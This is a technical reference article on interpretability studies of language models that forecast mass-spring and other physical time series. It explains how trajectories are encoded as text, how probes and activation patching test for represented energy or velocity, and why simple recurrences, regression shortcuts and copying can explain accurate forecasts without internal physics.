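# Internal representations of energy, displacement and velocity in language models that forecast numerical data

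## How a physical system becomes text for a language model to continue

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. The text can consist of numbers. If someone records the position of a vibrating mass ten times a second and lists the readings as text, the model can continue the list, and the continuation is a forecast of the motion. Models trained on text forecast some physical systems well without retraining, so several research groups have looked inside them for quantities physicists use, such as velocity and energy. Judging their findings requires some basic mechanics and a fairly exact understanding of how motion is converted into text.

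### One mass on one spring

A mass $m$ slides without friction along a track, joined to a wall by a spring of stiffness $k$. Its displacement $x$ is its position measured from the point where the spring neither pulls nor pushes, and its velocity $v$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The moving mass has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and the stretched or squeezed spring stores potential energy $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. UCF's *Oscillations*, a university textbook chapter, explains that without friction the sum of the two, the total energy, stays constant while the motion shifts energy back and forth between them. Physicists call such a constant total a conserved quantity. DAMTP's *The Lagrangian Formalism*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, defines the Lagrangian as kinetic energy minus potential energy, and this difference varies throughout the motion.

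Some numbers will be useful later. Let the mass be 1 kg and the stiffness 4 newtons per metre, and let someone pull the mass out to 0.5 m and release it. The total energy is 0.5 joules from then on. At the moment of release all of it is potential, so the Lagrangian is −0.5 joules; when the mass crosses the centre at 1 metre per second all of it is kinetic, and the Lagrangian is +0.5. A reading every tenth of a second gives

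0.500, 0.490, 0.461, 0.413, 0.348, …

Such a list of states at equally spaced times is a trajectory. Subtracting each number from the next gives the first differences, −0.010, −0.029, −0.048, −0.065. Each difference is the average velocity over that step multiplied by the time step. So a model can obtain velocity, up to a constant factor, just by subtracting neighbouring numbers, even if it does nothing else that resembles mechanics.

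The same definitions apply to several masses in a row. Each mass contributes kinetic energy, and each spring contributes potential energy that depends on how much its length differs from its natural length.

### From trajectory to prompt

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, choose their chunks by how often a string occurs in the training text, which splits numbers inconsistently. The tokenizer of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cuts 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can move the cuts. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, a procedure for avoiding this problem that most later work adapts. It rescales the series, keeps a fixed number of digits after the decimal point, drops the point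 because its place is then always the same, and puts a comma between time steps. For GPT-3, it also puts a space between digits so that each digit becomes its own token. Meta's LLaMA-2 already gives each digit its own token, and the extra spaces made its forecasts worse because they lengthen the sequence and make it less like the model's training text.

The rescaling has a small subtlety. Gruver and colleagues divide by a high percentile of the series and avoid the maximum, so that a few values exceed 1 and need one more digit. The prompt then contains examples of the digit count changing, and the model can write numbers larger than any it has seen. With an offset included, the transformation is

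$$x \to \frac{x-b}{a}, \qquad b = \min x - \beta\,(\max x - \min x),$$

where $a$ is the chosen percentile of $x-b$. Applied to the mass on the spring over many swings, with $\beta = 0.3$ and the 99th percentile, $b$ is −0.8 and $a$ is about 1.3. The readings become 1.000, 0.992, 0.970, 0.933, 0.883, and the prompt reads `1000,992,970,933,883`.

Converting the motion to text shifts its centre, where the spring is slack, from zero to about 0.615, so the square of the number in the text is no longer proportional to the potential energy. The conversion also removes information about the amplitude. If someone had pulled the same mass out twice as far, the energy would be four times as large, but the text would be identical.

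Other groups scale and format the numbers differently. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) rescale every series to the interval from 1.50 to 8.50 and write three digits per number, so the digit count never changes. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) rescale to whole numbers between 50 and 950 and pad them with zeros to three digits, as in `087,173,642`. They chose this form because the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 family encode every three-digit string as a single token. A series of 250 values then becomes 500 tokens, half of them commas.

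Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, searched for energy inside Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba that has one token per digit. Their study exists in two versions, which encode the motion differently. In the August 2025 version each position and each velocity of three masses is a separate series, and the model continues one series at a time with no instructions. The 2026 revision supplies positions only and interleaves the three masses in one prompt. One time step looks like this:

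`|0.531|0.123|0.912>>`

The numbers are the displacements of masses one, two and three, each preceded by a vertical bar, and the double bracket marks the end of the step. In the printed prompt, the data follow a statement that the model is a physics simulator and that the numbers are positions in a three-body mass-spring system. The exact format is uncertain. The supplement describes removing decimal points, and its worked example contains negative numbers, which the stated rescaling cannot produce. However, the printed prompt keeps the decimal points, and a later analysis in the same supplement skips "the decimal-point position", so the model's input probably included them.

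Whether each token holds one digit or three affects where a researcher can look for a number in the model's internal state. If a whole number is one token, the state at that token is the natural place to search for the number's value or its difference from the previous number. If the number is spread over several digit tokens, no single token represents it. In the 2026 revision, Song and colleagues read the model's state at the bar just before the third displacement, when the model has processed the current positions of masses one and two but has not yet produced the position of mass three.

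### Inside the model

The models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1-8B and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1-8B), each of which has two parts. For each token, attention computes weights for that token and the earlier ones, then brings in information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers in it at a given layer are called activations.

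After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a number is written digit by digit, the probabilities for the first digit form a coarse histogram of ten bins, and each further digit divides a bin into ten finer ones, as Liu and colleagues describe. To get a single forecast, Gruver and colleagues draw several continuations, for instance 20, and take the median at each time step.

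The model's weights stay frozen throughout this process. When its forecasts improve as the prompt grows longer, this is in-context learning, meaning that the model gets better at a task from the examples in its prompt alone. For trajectories, the context length is the number of past time steps in the prompt.

Researchers have a few standard ways to look for a physical quantity in the activations. The plainest is correlation. They take one coordinate $h$ of the residual stream at many time steps, take the energy or other quantity $Q$ at the same steps, and compute

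$$\rho(h,Q) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,Q)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_Q},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when no straight-line relation links the two.

A probe estimates the quantity as a weighted sum of all the activation coordinates. The researcher fits the weights on one set of examples and scores the probe on held-out examples. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

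A single coordinate of an activation vector often mixes several unrelated signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to separate them. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero at any one time. Song and colleagues used twice as many features as coordinates and correlated the features with energy.

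In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activation vector at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second, and records how the second run's output changes. If copying that one vector is enough to carry over an aspect of the first run's answer, the vector contained information that later layers use.

### Three ways to arrive at the next number

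Suppose, ignoring the rescaling for now, that a model has read 0.500, 0.490, 0.461, 0.413 and correctly writes 0.348. It could have computed this answer in quite different ways.

The model may estimate the velocity, and perhaps the energy, from recent displacements and use these quantities to compute the next displacement. If so, they should be present in the activations before the model begins to write the number. Their representations should also carry over between systems, so that a direction in the residual stream that tracks energy for one set of masses and springs also tracks it for another. Editing these representations should change the forecast as physics predicts. For example, raising the represented velocity at the last reading by 0.4 m/s should raise the predicted displacement a tenth of a second later by about 0.04 m.

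Or the model may apply a generic numerical rule, one that would serve as well for tide tables or electricity demand. In the example, 1.96 times the latest number minus the one before it gives the next: 1.96 × 0.413 − 0.461 = 0.348. A rule that gives the next number as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones is a linear recurrence, and a model could fit the weights to its prompt with no representation of springs or energy. (Rescaling only adds a constant to the sum.) Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, listed candidates of this type for small transformers that receive both displacement and velocity. They write the law of motion as a 2×2 matrix $A$ that turns the state $(x,v)$ into its rate of change. With $\Delta t$ for the time step, the candidates are:

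- a linear multistep method, which takes a weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change, and for which the model would need $A\Delta t$;
- a Taylor expansion, which starts from the latest state alone and needs the powers $(A\Delta t)^j$;
- the matrix exponential, which multiplies the latest state by $e^{A\Delta t}$ and is exact for a time step of any size.

A model that uses one of these methods should therefore have a particular matrix in its activations. Like the 1.96 in the recurrence, this matrix is constant along a trajectory. The energy is also constant, but it can be distinguished from the matrix if the input preserves amplitude, because pulling the mass out twice as far quadruples the energy and does not change the matrix.

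Differencing is the simplest generic rule. The model would take first differences, work out how they continue, and add the next one to the last number. If it does this, its activations should encode first differences. The physical account predicts nearly the same thing, because in a list of displacements a first difference is velocity times the time step, so finding first differences in the activations would support both accounts. Finding that the model computes the same differences for number series that don't come from a physical system would favor the generic account.

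Copying requires even less. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, reduced it to a short algorithm after observing that Chronos, a transformer trained on time series, often forecasts this way. The algorithm takes the last $D$ values of the series, finds the earlier stretch of the same length at the smallest distance from them, and pastes in whatever followed it. The mass in the example repeats its motion about every 31 steps, so a prompt somewhat longer than that already contains a near-perfect match. Language models have attention circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such heads together could carry out the whole algorithm. A copying model should attend strongly to the tokens just after the best-matching stretch, and its activations should carry the old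 value found there. It doesn't need velocity or energy, so editing a direction that happens to track energy should not change its forecast.

Forecast accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned the law of motion or is copying from its context. Zhang and Gilpin show that pure copying also improves as the context grows, because a longer history contains closer matches. A model can also combine mechanisms by copying the output of a generic rule. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that looks up an earlier first difference, where an ordinary induction head would look up an earlier token, and adds it to the last number.

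### Correlated, decodable, causally used

The statement that a model "represents energy" can carry three different claims, and papers slide between them easily.

A quantity is correlated with activations when some coordinate or feature rises and falls with it. This is weak evidence that the model computes the quantity, because physical quantities are so closely related to one another. For the single mass, the Lagrangian equals the total energy minus $kx^2$. The energy is constant along any one trajectory, so an activation that correlates with the Lagrangian has an equally strong correlation, of opposite sign, with the square of the displacement. The correlation cannot show which of the two the model computes, if it computes either.

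A quantity is decodable when a probe recovers it on data that was not used to fit the probe. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, call a quantity $\phi$ decodable to within $\epsilon$ at a layer if some weighted sum of that layer's activations reaches an $R^2$ of at least $1-\epsilon$ under cross-validation. No single coordinate needs to correlate well with $\phi$, since the information may be spread over thousands of them. A failed linear probe does not prove that the quantity is absent, so Kantamneni and colleagues also probe for its powers. They also give an example of how little the output reveals about how the network computed it. To find $y_2$ from $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$ under the rule $y = wx$, a network can compute $y_1/x_1$, which is $w$, and multiply by $x_2$, or it can compute $x_2/x_1$ and multiply by $y_1$ without ever computing $w$.

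A quantity is causally used when changing its represented value changes the output in the way the new value predicts. Liao and Cao, who say "deployed" for this, test it with an interchange. They take the direction $\hat u$ that the probe found, and overwrite the component of the activation $h(s)$ along it with the component from a donor state $s'$:

$$h' = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\langle \hat u, h(s')\rangle - \langle \hat u, h(s)\rangle\big).$$

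The model then completes its forecast from $h'$. The test measures the correlation, over many pairs of states, between the change in a number read off the forecast and the difference in $\phi$ between donor and target. A correlation near 1 means that the forecast follows the donor's value, and one near 0 means that the later layers don't use it. The result counts only if a random direction and a direction fitted to shuffled labels both give correlations near zero. A null result still needs care because the network may store the same quantity along several directions. In that case, overwriting one leaves the others intact, and the test understates how much the model uses the quantity.

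Kantamneni and colleagues rank their own criteria on a similar scale. They count two findings as correlational evidence: that a quantity can be predicted from the activations, and that models which encode it better also forecast better. They call the evidence weakly causal if the quantity accounts for nearly all the variation in some activation vector, reasoning that a vector is unlikely to encode a quantity so fully if the network does not use it. Only an intervention that shifts the output to a predicted value counts as strong evidence. Setting activations to zero and seeing the forecast get worse does not meet that standard, because almost any damage to a network makes its forecasts worse.

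## What the mathematics requires of a forecaster

A model's accurate forecasts of a vibrating mass are a reason to expect energy or velocity in its activations only if accurate forecasting requires those quantities. For ideal springs, algebra shows that forecasting requires very little physics. The derivations below are this reference's own analysis except where a source is named.

### One spring, one coefficient

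For a mass on a spring without friction, Newton's second law gives $m\ddot x = -kx$. The mass swings at the angular frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$. Kantamneni and colleagues write the exact position after $n$ time steps as

$$x(n) = x(0)\cos(n\omega\Delta t) + \frac{v(0)}{\omega}\sin(n\omega\Delta t).$$

Both the cosine and the sine have a convenient property: the value one step later plus the value one step earlier equals $2\cos(\omega\Delta t)$ times the present value. The whole motion inherits it, so

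$$x(n+1) = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x(n) - x(n-1).$$

Suppose $\omega = 1$ radian per second, $\Delta t = 0.1$ s, and the mass starts from rest at 1.000. The coefficient is $2\cos 0.1 = 1.990008$. The second reading is 0.9950, and the rule gives the third as 1.990008 × 0.995004 − 1 = 0.9801, which is correct. Repeating the step continues the list indefinitely.

The rule does not include energy or amplitude, and mass and stiffness enter only through their ratio, in its one coefficient. Pan and Duraisamy (2019), in *On the Structure of Time-delay Embedding in Linear Models*, proved a general version for periodic signals with zero average. A signal with $R$ frequencies needs the present value and $2R-1$ earlier ones, so a signal with one frequency needs just one earlier value. The weights depend on the frequencies but not on their amplitudes, so the same weights can continue a gentle vibration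 or a violent one. If the readings don't average zero, as after LLMTime's rescaling, the rule needs an added constant or one more past value.

Velocity is less easy to dismiss, because the same rule has a second form:

$$x(n+1) - x(n) = \big[x(n) - x(n-1)\big] - \big(2 - 2\cos\omega\Delta t\big)\,x(n).$$

In this form, the next first difference is the last one minus a small fraction of the displacement. In the example, the last difference is −0.0050, the correction is 0.00999 × 0.9950 = 0.0099, and the next difference is −0.0149. This is nearly how a physics student would program Newton's law, with the spring's pull changing the velocity at each step. The two forms give identical forecasts, so only the activations could show whether a model computes the difference as an intermediate step. A model that receives velocities as input could also use the matrix exponential.

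Nor does a forecast that conserves energy show that the model represents energy. Write $c$ for $2\cos(\omega\Delta t)$. Substituting the recurrence into

$$x(n)^2 - c\,x(n)\,x(n-1) + x(n-1)^2$$

shows that the expression has the same value at every step, and for a given spring that value is proportional to the energy. Anyone who applies the recurrence accurately will therefore produce a trajectory of constant energy without ever calculating it.

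Springs that don't obey the simple force law have no such linear rule, but two positions can still be enough to predict the next. *Variational Learning of Euler–Lagrange Dynamics from Data* (Ober-Blöbaum and Offen, 2021) uses a discrete equation of motion that links three consecutive positions, so that two of them determine the third. The method learns from positions alone and can compute velocities afterwards.

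### Why rounding makes a longer prompt useful

With exact readings, three numbers would fix the coefficient, since $c = [x(n+1) + x(n-1)]/x(n)$. A prompt contains rounded readings. To three decimals the example runs

1.000, 0.995, 0.980, 0.955, 0.921, 0.878, 0.825, 0.765, 0.697, 0.622, 0.540, 0.454, 0.362, …

The triple 0.622, 0.540, 0.454 gives $c = 1.9926$, which corresponds to a frequency of 0.86. The triple one step later, 0.540, 0.454, 0.362, gives 1.9868 and a frequency of 1.15. The true frequency is 1. The errors are small in $c$ but large in the frequency because a coefficient of exactly 2 would mean extrapolating in a straight line. Only the difference between 2 and the true coefficient, 1.9900, carries information about the spring, and rounding the readings changes that difference of 0.01 substantially. A forecaster that used a frequency of 0.86 would be wrong by up to 0.44 after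 32 steps.

Pooling the readings repairs this. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat c = \frac{\sum_n x(n)\,[x(n-1)+x(n+1)]}{\sum_n x(n)^2},$$

and over the first 17 rounded readings it comes to 1.99001, or a frequency of 0.9998. Some of that accuracy is luck, but most of the rounding errors do cancel in the sum.

Statisticians have a limit for how well any unbiased method can do, the Cramér–Rao bound. *Optimization and performance of an optical cardio-magnetometer*, a study of an instrument that measures the heart's magnetic field, gives it for the frequency of a sine wave in random noise:

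$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\omega) \ge \frac{12\,\sigma^2}{A^2\,T^2\,N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $A$ the root-mean-square amplitude, $T$ the length of the record and $N$ the number of readings. Rounding to three decimals acts roughly like noise with $\sigma = 0.00029$. (Only roughly, because rounding errors in a simulated trajectory follow a fixed pattern.) For the example, the smallest possible standard error of the frequency is about 0.00003 after 64 readings and 0.000001 after 512. Finer rounding helps as well. Stoica, Shang and Cheng (2022), in *The Cramér-Rao Bound for Signal Parameter Estimation from Quantized Data*, showed that the bound for rounded noisy data falls steadily towards the bound for unrounded data as the rounding becomes finer.

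Extra readings improve a frequency estimate most when they lengthen the record. In *Reshaped Three-Body Interactions and the Observation of an Efimov State* (2023), a cold-atom experiment that relies on measuring oscillation frequencies, the bound on the variance falls as $1/N^3$ when additional readings lengthen the record, but only as $1/N$ when they sample the same stretch more densely. In *Rapid parameter determination of discrete damped sinusoidal oscillations*, Visschers, Wilson and colleagues (2020) fit recurrences to optical signals and give a practical reason to avoid very dense sampling: noise swamps the small change between readings that are too close together.

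If a model fits a recurrence to the readings, its forecasts should improve as the context grows. The bound also shows how much improvement is reasonable. An error of 0.00003 in the frequency shifts the phase by about 0.001 radian over the next 32 steps, which is too small to change most printed digits. An efficient estimator therefore gains little from more than 64 readings of a single spring. If a model's forecasts kept improving markedly beyond that point, it would be estimating inefficiently or doing something else.

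### Three masses in a free chain

Song and colleagues use three masses in a line, with one spring between the first and second and another between the second and third. No spring attaches the chain to a wall. With natural lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, and with the masses in their original order, the equations of motion are

$$\begin{aligned} m_1\ddot x_1 &= k_1(x_2 - x_1 - l_1),\\ m_2\ddot x_2 &= -k_1(x_2 - x_1 - l_1) + k_2(x_3 - x_2 - l_2),\\ m_3\ddot x_3 &= -k_2(x_3 - x_2 - l_2). \end{aligned}$$

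The equations of motion are linear, and their solution combines a drift of the whole chain at constant speed with two patterns of vibration, each with its own frequency. Every coordinate is therefore the sum of a constant, a term proportional to time, and two sinusoids with frequencies $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$.

Gaspard de Prony's classical method handles sums of this kind. As *Modifications of Prony's Method for the Recovery and Sparse Approximation* (2020) explains, a sum of $M$ exponentials obeys a linear recurrence of order $M$ with constant coefficients, and $2M$ evenly spaced samples are enough to find them. Each sinusoid counts as two exponentials. The drift corresponds to a repeated root at 1 in the recurrence's characteristic polynomial, which is

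$$(z-1)^2\,(z^2 - c_a z + 1)\,(z^2 - c_b z + 1), \qquad c_a = 2\cos\omega_a\Delta t,\quad c_b = 2\cos\omega_b\Delta t.$$

Its degree is six. Each coordinate is thus a fixed weighted sum of its own six previous values, and the weights are the same for all three masses. With $p = c_a + c_b$ and $q = c_a c_b$, the rule is

$$\begin{aligned} x(n+1) = {}& (p+2)\,[x(n)+x(n-4)] - (3+2p+q)\,[x(n-1)+x(n-3)]\\ & + (4+2p+2q)\,x(n-2) - x(n-5). \end{aligned}$$

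Only $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so eight exact readings of one mass would normally determine them. Rescaling the readings does not change the rule, because the root at 1 absorbs any added constant. The rule also holds for velocities, which made up half of the series in the August 2025 version of the study. Chains of two and four masses have recurrences of order four and eight, respectively.

Rounding causes much larger errors with this rule than with the rule for one spring. Let all three masses be 1 kg and both springs 1 newton per metre, which gives frequencies of 1 and $\sqrt 3$. At $\Delta t = 0.1$ the six weights are 5.960, −14.841, 19.761, −14.841, 5.960 and −1. The weights that extrapolate a fifth-degree polynomial are close to these, at 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1, and again the small differences reflect the physics. Such large weights of alternating sign multiply the rounding error about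 thirtyfold. A forecaster that used the exact weights but applied them only to the last six printed numbers would typically miss by 0.009, or nine units in the last place. With one spring the corresponding error is 0.0006.

The solution is to base the forecast on more of the past. Pan and Duraisamy found that using additional past values, or a lower sampling rate, makes the fitting problem numerically better conditioned. A transformer has access to the past values it would need, because its attention can reach the whole prompt. Longer prompts also matter more here than with one spring, because the forecaster must fit two vibrations and a drift, and must average away a much more damaging error.

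The derivation fails when two masses pass through each other, which the simulation permits. Song and colleagues define the energy of each spring by the distance between its ends, so the force abruptly reverses direction at a crossing. The recurrence is then wrong for any seven consecutive readings that span the crossing. It works again with the same weights once all seven readings come after the crossing, because the crossing changes the resting arrangement but not the stiffnesses. Song and colleagues describe the dynamics they study as nonlinear, but in these chains the nonlinearity occurs only at crossings. How often crossings happen depends on how far the simulation displaces the masses relative to the springs' natural lengths.

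### The third mass follows from the other two

The task in the 2026 revision requires less than this. The prompt supplies the true displacements of masses one and two at every step, including the forecast steps, and the model predicts only the displacement of mass three.

The springs push and pull the masses in equal and opposite pairs, so the total momentum $P = m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + m_3v_3$ is constant. The mass-weighted sum of positions therefore grows at a constant rate, $m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + m_3x_3 = C + Pt$, and rearranging gives

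$$x_3 = \frac{C}{m_3} + \frac{P}{m_3}\,t - \frac{m_1}{m_3}\,x_1 - \frac{m_2}{m_3}\,x_2.$$

This is exact, and it also holds through crossings. Suppose the masses are 1, 2 and 1 kg and the equation is $x_3 = 4.0 + 0.4t - x_1 - 2x_2$. If the prompt gives positions of 0.120 and 1.010 for the first two masses at 0.1 s, the third must be at 1.900, which can be calculated without using the springs.

A forecaster doesn't need the masses either. Each past step in the prompt is an example with output $x_3$ and inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and the step number. Ordinary linear regression on these examples recovers the equation by fitting a constant and three slopes. Rescaling each coordinate separately changes these four numbers but not the form of the equation. This method doesn't use stiffness, energy or the velocity of any individual mass, although the slope on the step number reflects the total momentum.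 It was not available in the August 2025 version, where the model was given one series at a time.

Transformers can learn to do regression of this kind. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which transformers trained on linear regression problems match the error of least squares using examples in the prompt. Unlike a language model, those transformers were trained on the task. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt format with one to four inputs and up to 49 worked examples, which would suit a direct test of language models.

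Three-digit rounding limits the shortcut in two ways. First, the fitted slopes multiply the rounding errors in $x_1$ and $x_2$. With slopes near 1, the forecast is still accurate to about the last digit, but if the third mass barely moves while the others swing widely, the slopes in rescaled units are large and the last digit or two become unreliable. Second, drift widens the range of positions that the three digits must cover. If a chain drifts at 0.1 m/s while its masses swing by half a metre either way, its positions span about 1.6 m in 64 steps and 11 m in 1,024. With LLMTime's rescaling, the last printed digit then represents 2 mm in the short prompt and 15 mm in the long one, so the longer prompt supplies more examples but describes each of them more coarsely.

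As a baseline, a researcher could fit the four-coefficient regression to the same rounded prompts and compare its errors with the model's. If the regression did as well or better, the model's accuracy would not be evidence that it simulates the springs. Changing the prompt could test more directly whether the model uses the shortcut or a simulation. The researcher could raise the supplied value of $x_1$ by 0.01 at the step being forecast and leave earlier values unchanged. If the model uses the shortcut, its predicted $x_3$ should immediately fall by $m_1/m_3$ times 0.01, adjusted for the rescaling. If it advances the third mass from earlier positions by Newton's law, its prediction should not change at that step. The growth of errors would also help distinguish the two, since the shortcut starts from true values at every step while a simulation accumulates its own errors.

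### What positions leave undetermined

A 10 kg mass on a spring of 40 newtons per metre has the same acceleration at each displacement as the 1 kg mass on its spring of 4. If someone releases both masses from 0.5 m, their positions over time are identical, but the 1 kg system has 0.5 joules of energy and the 10 kg system has 5. In general, multiplying all masses and spring constants by the same factor multiplies the energy by that factor and doesn't change the trajectory.

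Engineers also face this problem when they infer physical models from data. *PH-Symb* (El Messaoudi, Cherifi and colleagues, 2026) fits models made up of an energy function and matrices that describe how energy moves through the system and leaves it. It notes that multiplying the energy function by a constant and dividing the exchange and loss matrices by the same constant gives the same motion, so data on the motion alone cannot fix the constant. The paper solves this by measuring a second signal, chosen so that its product with the input is the power supplied, but a prompt of positions contains no comparable signal.

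Lagrangians have the same freedom and more. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen have to add regularisation terms when they learn one, because the motions do not determine it uniquely. *PHAST* (2026), which introduces a forecasting architecture with mechanics built in, notes that even noise-free trajectories can leave the masses and the potential energy undetermined, because different combinations of the two forecast about equally well. In its double pendulum experiments, the model learned the correct masses when it was given either the exact potential or its general form.

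Rescaling also removes the amplitude, whose square is a second factor in the energy. For the free chain, a forecaster could in principle use a long enough prompt to infer the ratios between the masses, the ratio of each stiffness to each mass, and the relative amplitudes. It still could not infer the overall scales of mass and length, and the total energy is proportional to the mass scale and to the square of the length scale.

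A probe might nevertheless recover energy to some extent, because the systems in an experiment come from limited ranges. Consider four equally likely systems in which the mass is 1 or 2 kg, the stiffness is 1 or 2 newtons per metre, and the amplitude is always 1 m. The energy is half the stiffness, and the squared frequency is the stiffness divided by the mass:

| Mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/m) | Squared frequency | Energy (J) |
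|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

Across the four, squared frequency and energy have a correlation of 0.69. A forecaster that fits the recurrence must encode the frequency in some form, and an activation that encoded only frequency would look like a fairly good energy detector. The correlation would shrink if the amplitudes, which rescaling hides, varied widely. Song and colleagues draw masses, stiffnesses and natural lengths from uniform distributions over fixed ranges, but they do not state the ranges, so readers cannot calculate how well frequency alone predicts energy in their task.

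### Three energies, one correlation

Along a frictionless trajectory the total energy $E$ is constant, which ties the other energies together. With $V$ for potential energy, the kinetic energy $T$ and the Lagrangian $L$ are

$$T = E - V, \qquad L = T - V = E - 2V.$$

Within one trajectory, therefore, all three rise and fall together or in exact opposition. Correlation ignores added constants and changes of scale, so any activation $h$ satisfies

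$$\rho(h,T) = \rho(h,L) = -\rho(h,V).$$

Within a trajectory, the total energy $E$ is constant, so the absolute correlations with kinetic energy $T$, potential energy $V$ and the Lagrangian $L$ are equal, and a study that reports all three has only one finding. The correlation with $E$ is undefined because a constant has no variance. Pooling many trajectories, as Song and colleagues do when they correlate Qwen3's activations with energy, gives somewhat more information because $E$ differs between systems. But $E$ and $L$ are the sum and difference of $T$ and $V$, so the four correlations still contain at most two independent results.

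For a single spring, all of these correlations reduce to the correlation with squared displacement, provided that displacement is measured from the rest position. LLMTime's rescaling puts the rest position near 0.615, so the square of the printed number has a correlation of only 0.15 with the potential energy over whole swings. Someone who used this raw square as a control would wrongly conclude that energy explains the activations much better than displacement does. The fair control is the square of the distance from the rest position, and for a single spring the rest position is the average of the series over whole swings.

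In the free chain no coordinate has a fixed rest position. The potential energy is

$$V = \tfrac12 k_1(x_2-x_1-l_1)^2 + \tfrac12 k_2(x_3-x_2-l_2)^2,$$

which depends on how far each spring is stretched, and $x_3^2$ is a poor substitute for it. The natural controls are the squared extensions of the two springs.

Squares of the readings might also appear in the activations for a reason unrelated to energy. The forecasting rules in this section are linear, so they never multiply one reading by another once their weights are known, but estimating those weights by least squares does. For a single spring, the least-squares formula divides by a sum of terms $x(n)^2$. If $x$ is measured from the rest position, multiplying each term by the constant $k/2$ gives the potential energy at that step. A transformer that estimated its coefficient this way would therefore contain activations that closely follow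 the potential energy.

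## Forecast accuracy of models trained on text

Ideal springs are so easy to forecast that accuracy on them is weak evidence of what a model represents. In 2023 Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 could continue recorded series without any training on them. Accuracy on harder systems like these might be better evidence, but a good forecast of a series such as electricity demand cannot show whether the model found the rule behind it, because nobody knows exactly what that rule is.

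### LLaMA-2 on random and chaotic series

Liu and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 about a thousand steps from each of several systems whose rules they knew, with no instructions. The simplest was a four-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities that they drew at random. They also used the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t(1-x_t)$, with and without added noise. The map is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting values grow exponentially. The other systems were one coordinate of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model of convection in the atmosphere, and two kinds of random walk, Brownian motion and geometric Brownian motion, which economists use to model share prices.

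For the Markov chain, each state was a single digit. Liu and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the four allowed digits and rescaled them to add up to 1. For three-digit numbers, they had to refine the model's histogram digit by digit. At full resolution, each value in the series takes 100 runs, one for every possible pair of first two digits. Their algorithm, Hierarchy-PDF, reduces the computation by storing results for the text that the runs share and refining only the bins with high probability.

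Liu and colleagues then compared the model's distribution $\tilde p$ with the true one $p$. For random systems, the error was the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln\int\sqrt{p(x)\,\tilde p(x)}\,dx$, which is zero when the two agree. For deterministic systems, it was the squared difference between the true next value and the mean of $\tilde p$. In most systems the error fell roughly as a power of the context length, so each doubling of the prompt length cut it by about the same fraction. They call this an in-context scaling law. The exceptions were the two random walks, whose errors levelled off after about 100 steps. The proposed reason is that a random walk keeps moving into new ranges of values, so the model may ignore its older values.

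The model correctly predicted both the average and the spread of the next value in the noisy logistic map. The spread depends on the slope of the map at the present value, and the model's predicted spread followed this relation. The match was best at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Liu and colleagues chose this temperature, which sharpens the model's probabilities, after trying several. The model is unlikely to have memorised these series, since there are $10^{3000}$ possible sequences of a thousand three-digit numbers and the training text had about $10^{12}$ tokens.

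The model could have produced these results without learning the "governing principles" that the paper's title says it learned. Counting how often one state followed another is enough to forecast a Markov chain, and a simple counting model had an error curve similar to LLaMA-2's. On the noisy logistic map, LLaMA-2 with a long prompt beat a small neural network trained on the same values, even though the network had the correct bell-shaped distribution built in. But the map keeps returning close to its earlier values, so a forecaster could also do well by looking up what followed a similar value earlier in the series.

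### Partial differential equations

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity, such as the temperature along a rod, varies in space and time. In *Text-trained LLMs can zero-shot extrapolate PDE dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four such equations, and repeated the tests on Microsoft's Phi-4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They wrote the values as three-digit numbers, with commas between points in space and semicolons between time steps. Most of the results concern the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how the components of an alloy separate. The other three equations describe heat flow, waves and the spread of a population.

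With 14 points in space and between 2 and 40 time steps, the error in forecasting the final state was roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. With 50 time steps, the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in space. Conventional solvers usually don't get worse on a finer grid, but a language model has to write a longer string of numbers for a finer grid. When the models had to continue from their own output for ten steps, the errors grew steadily without diverging.

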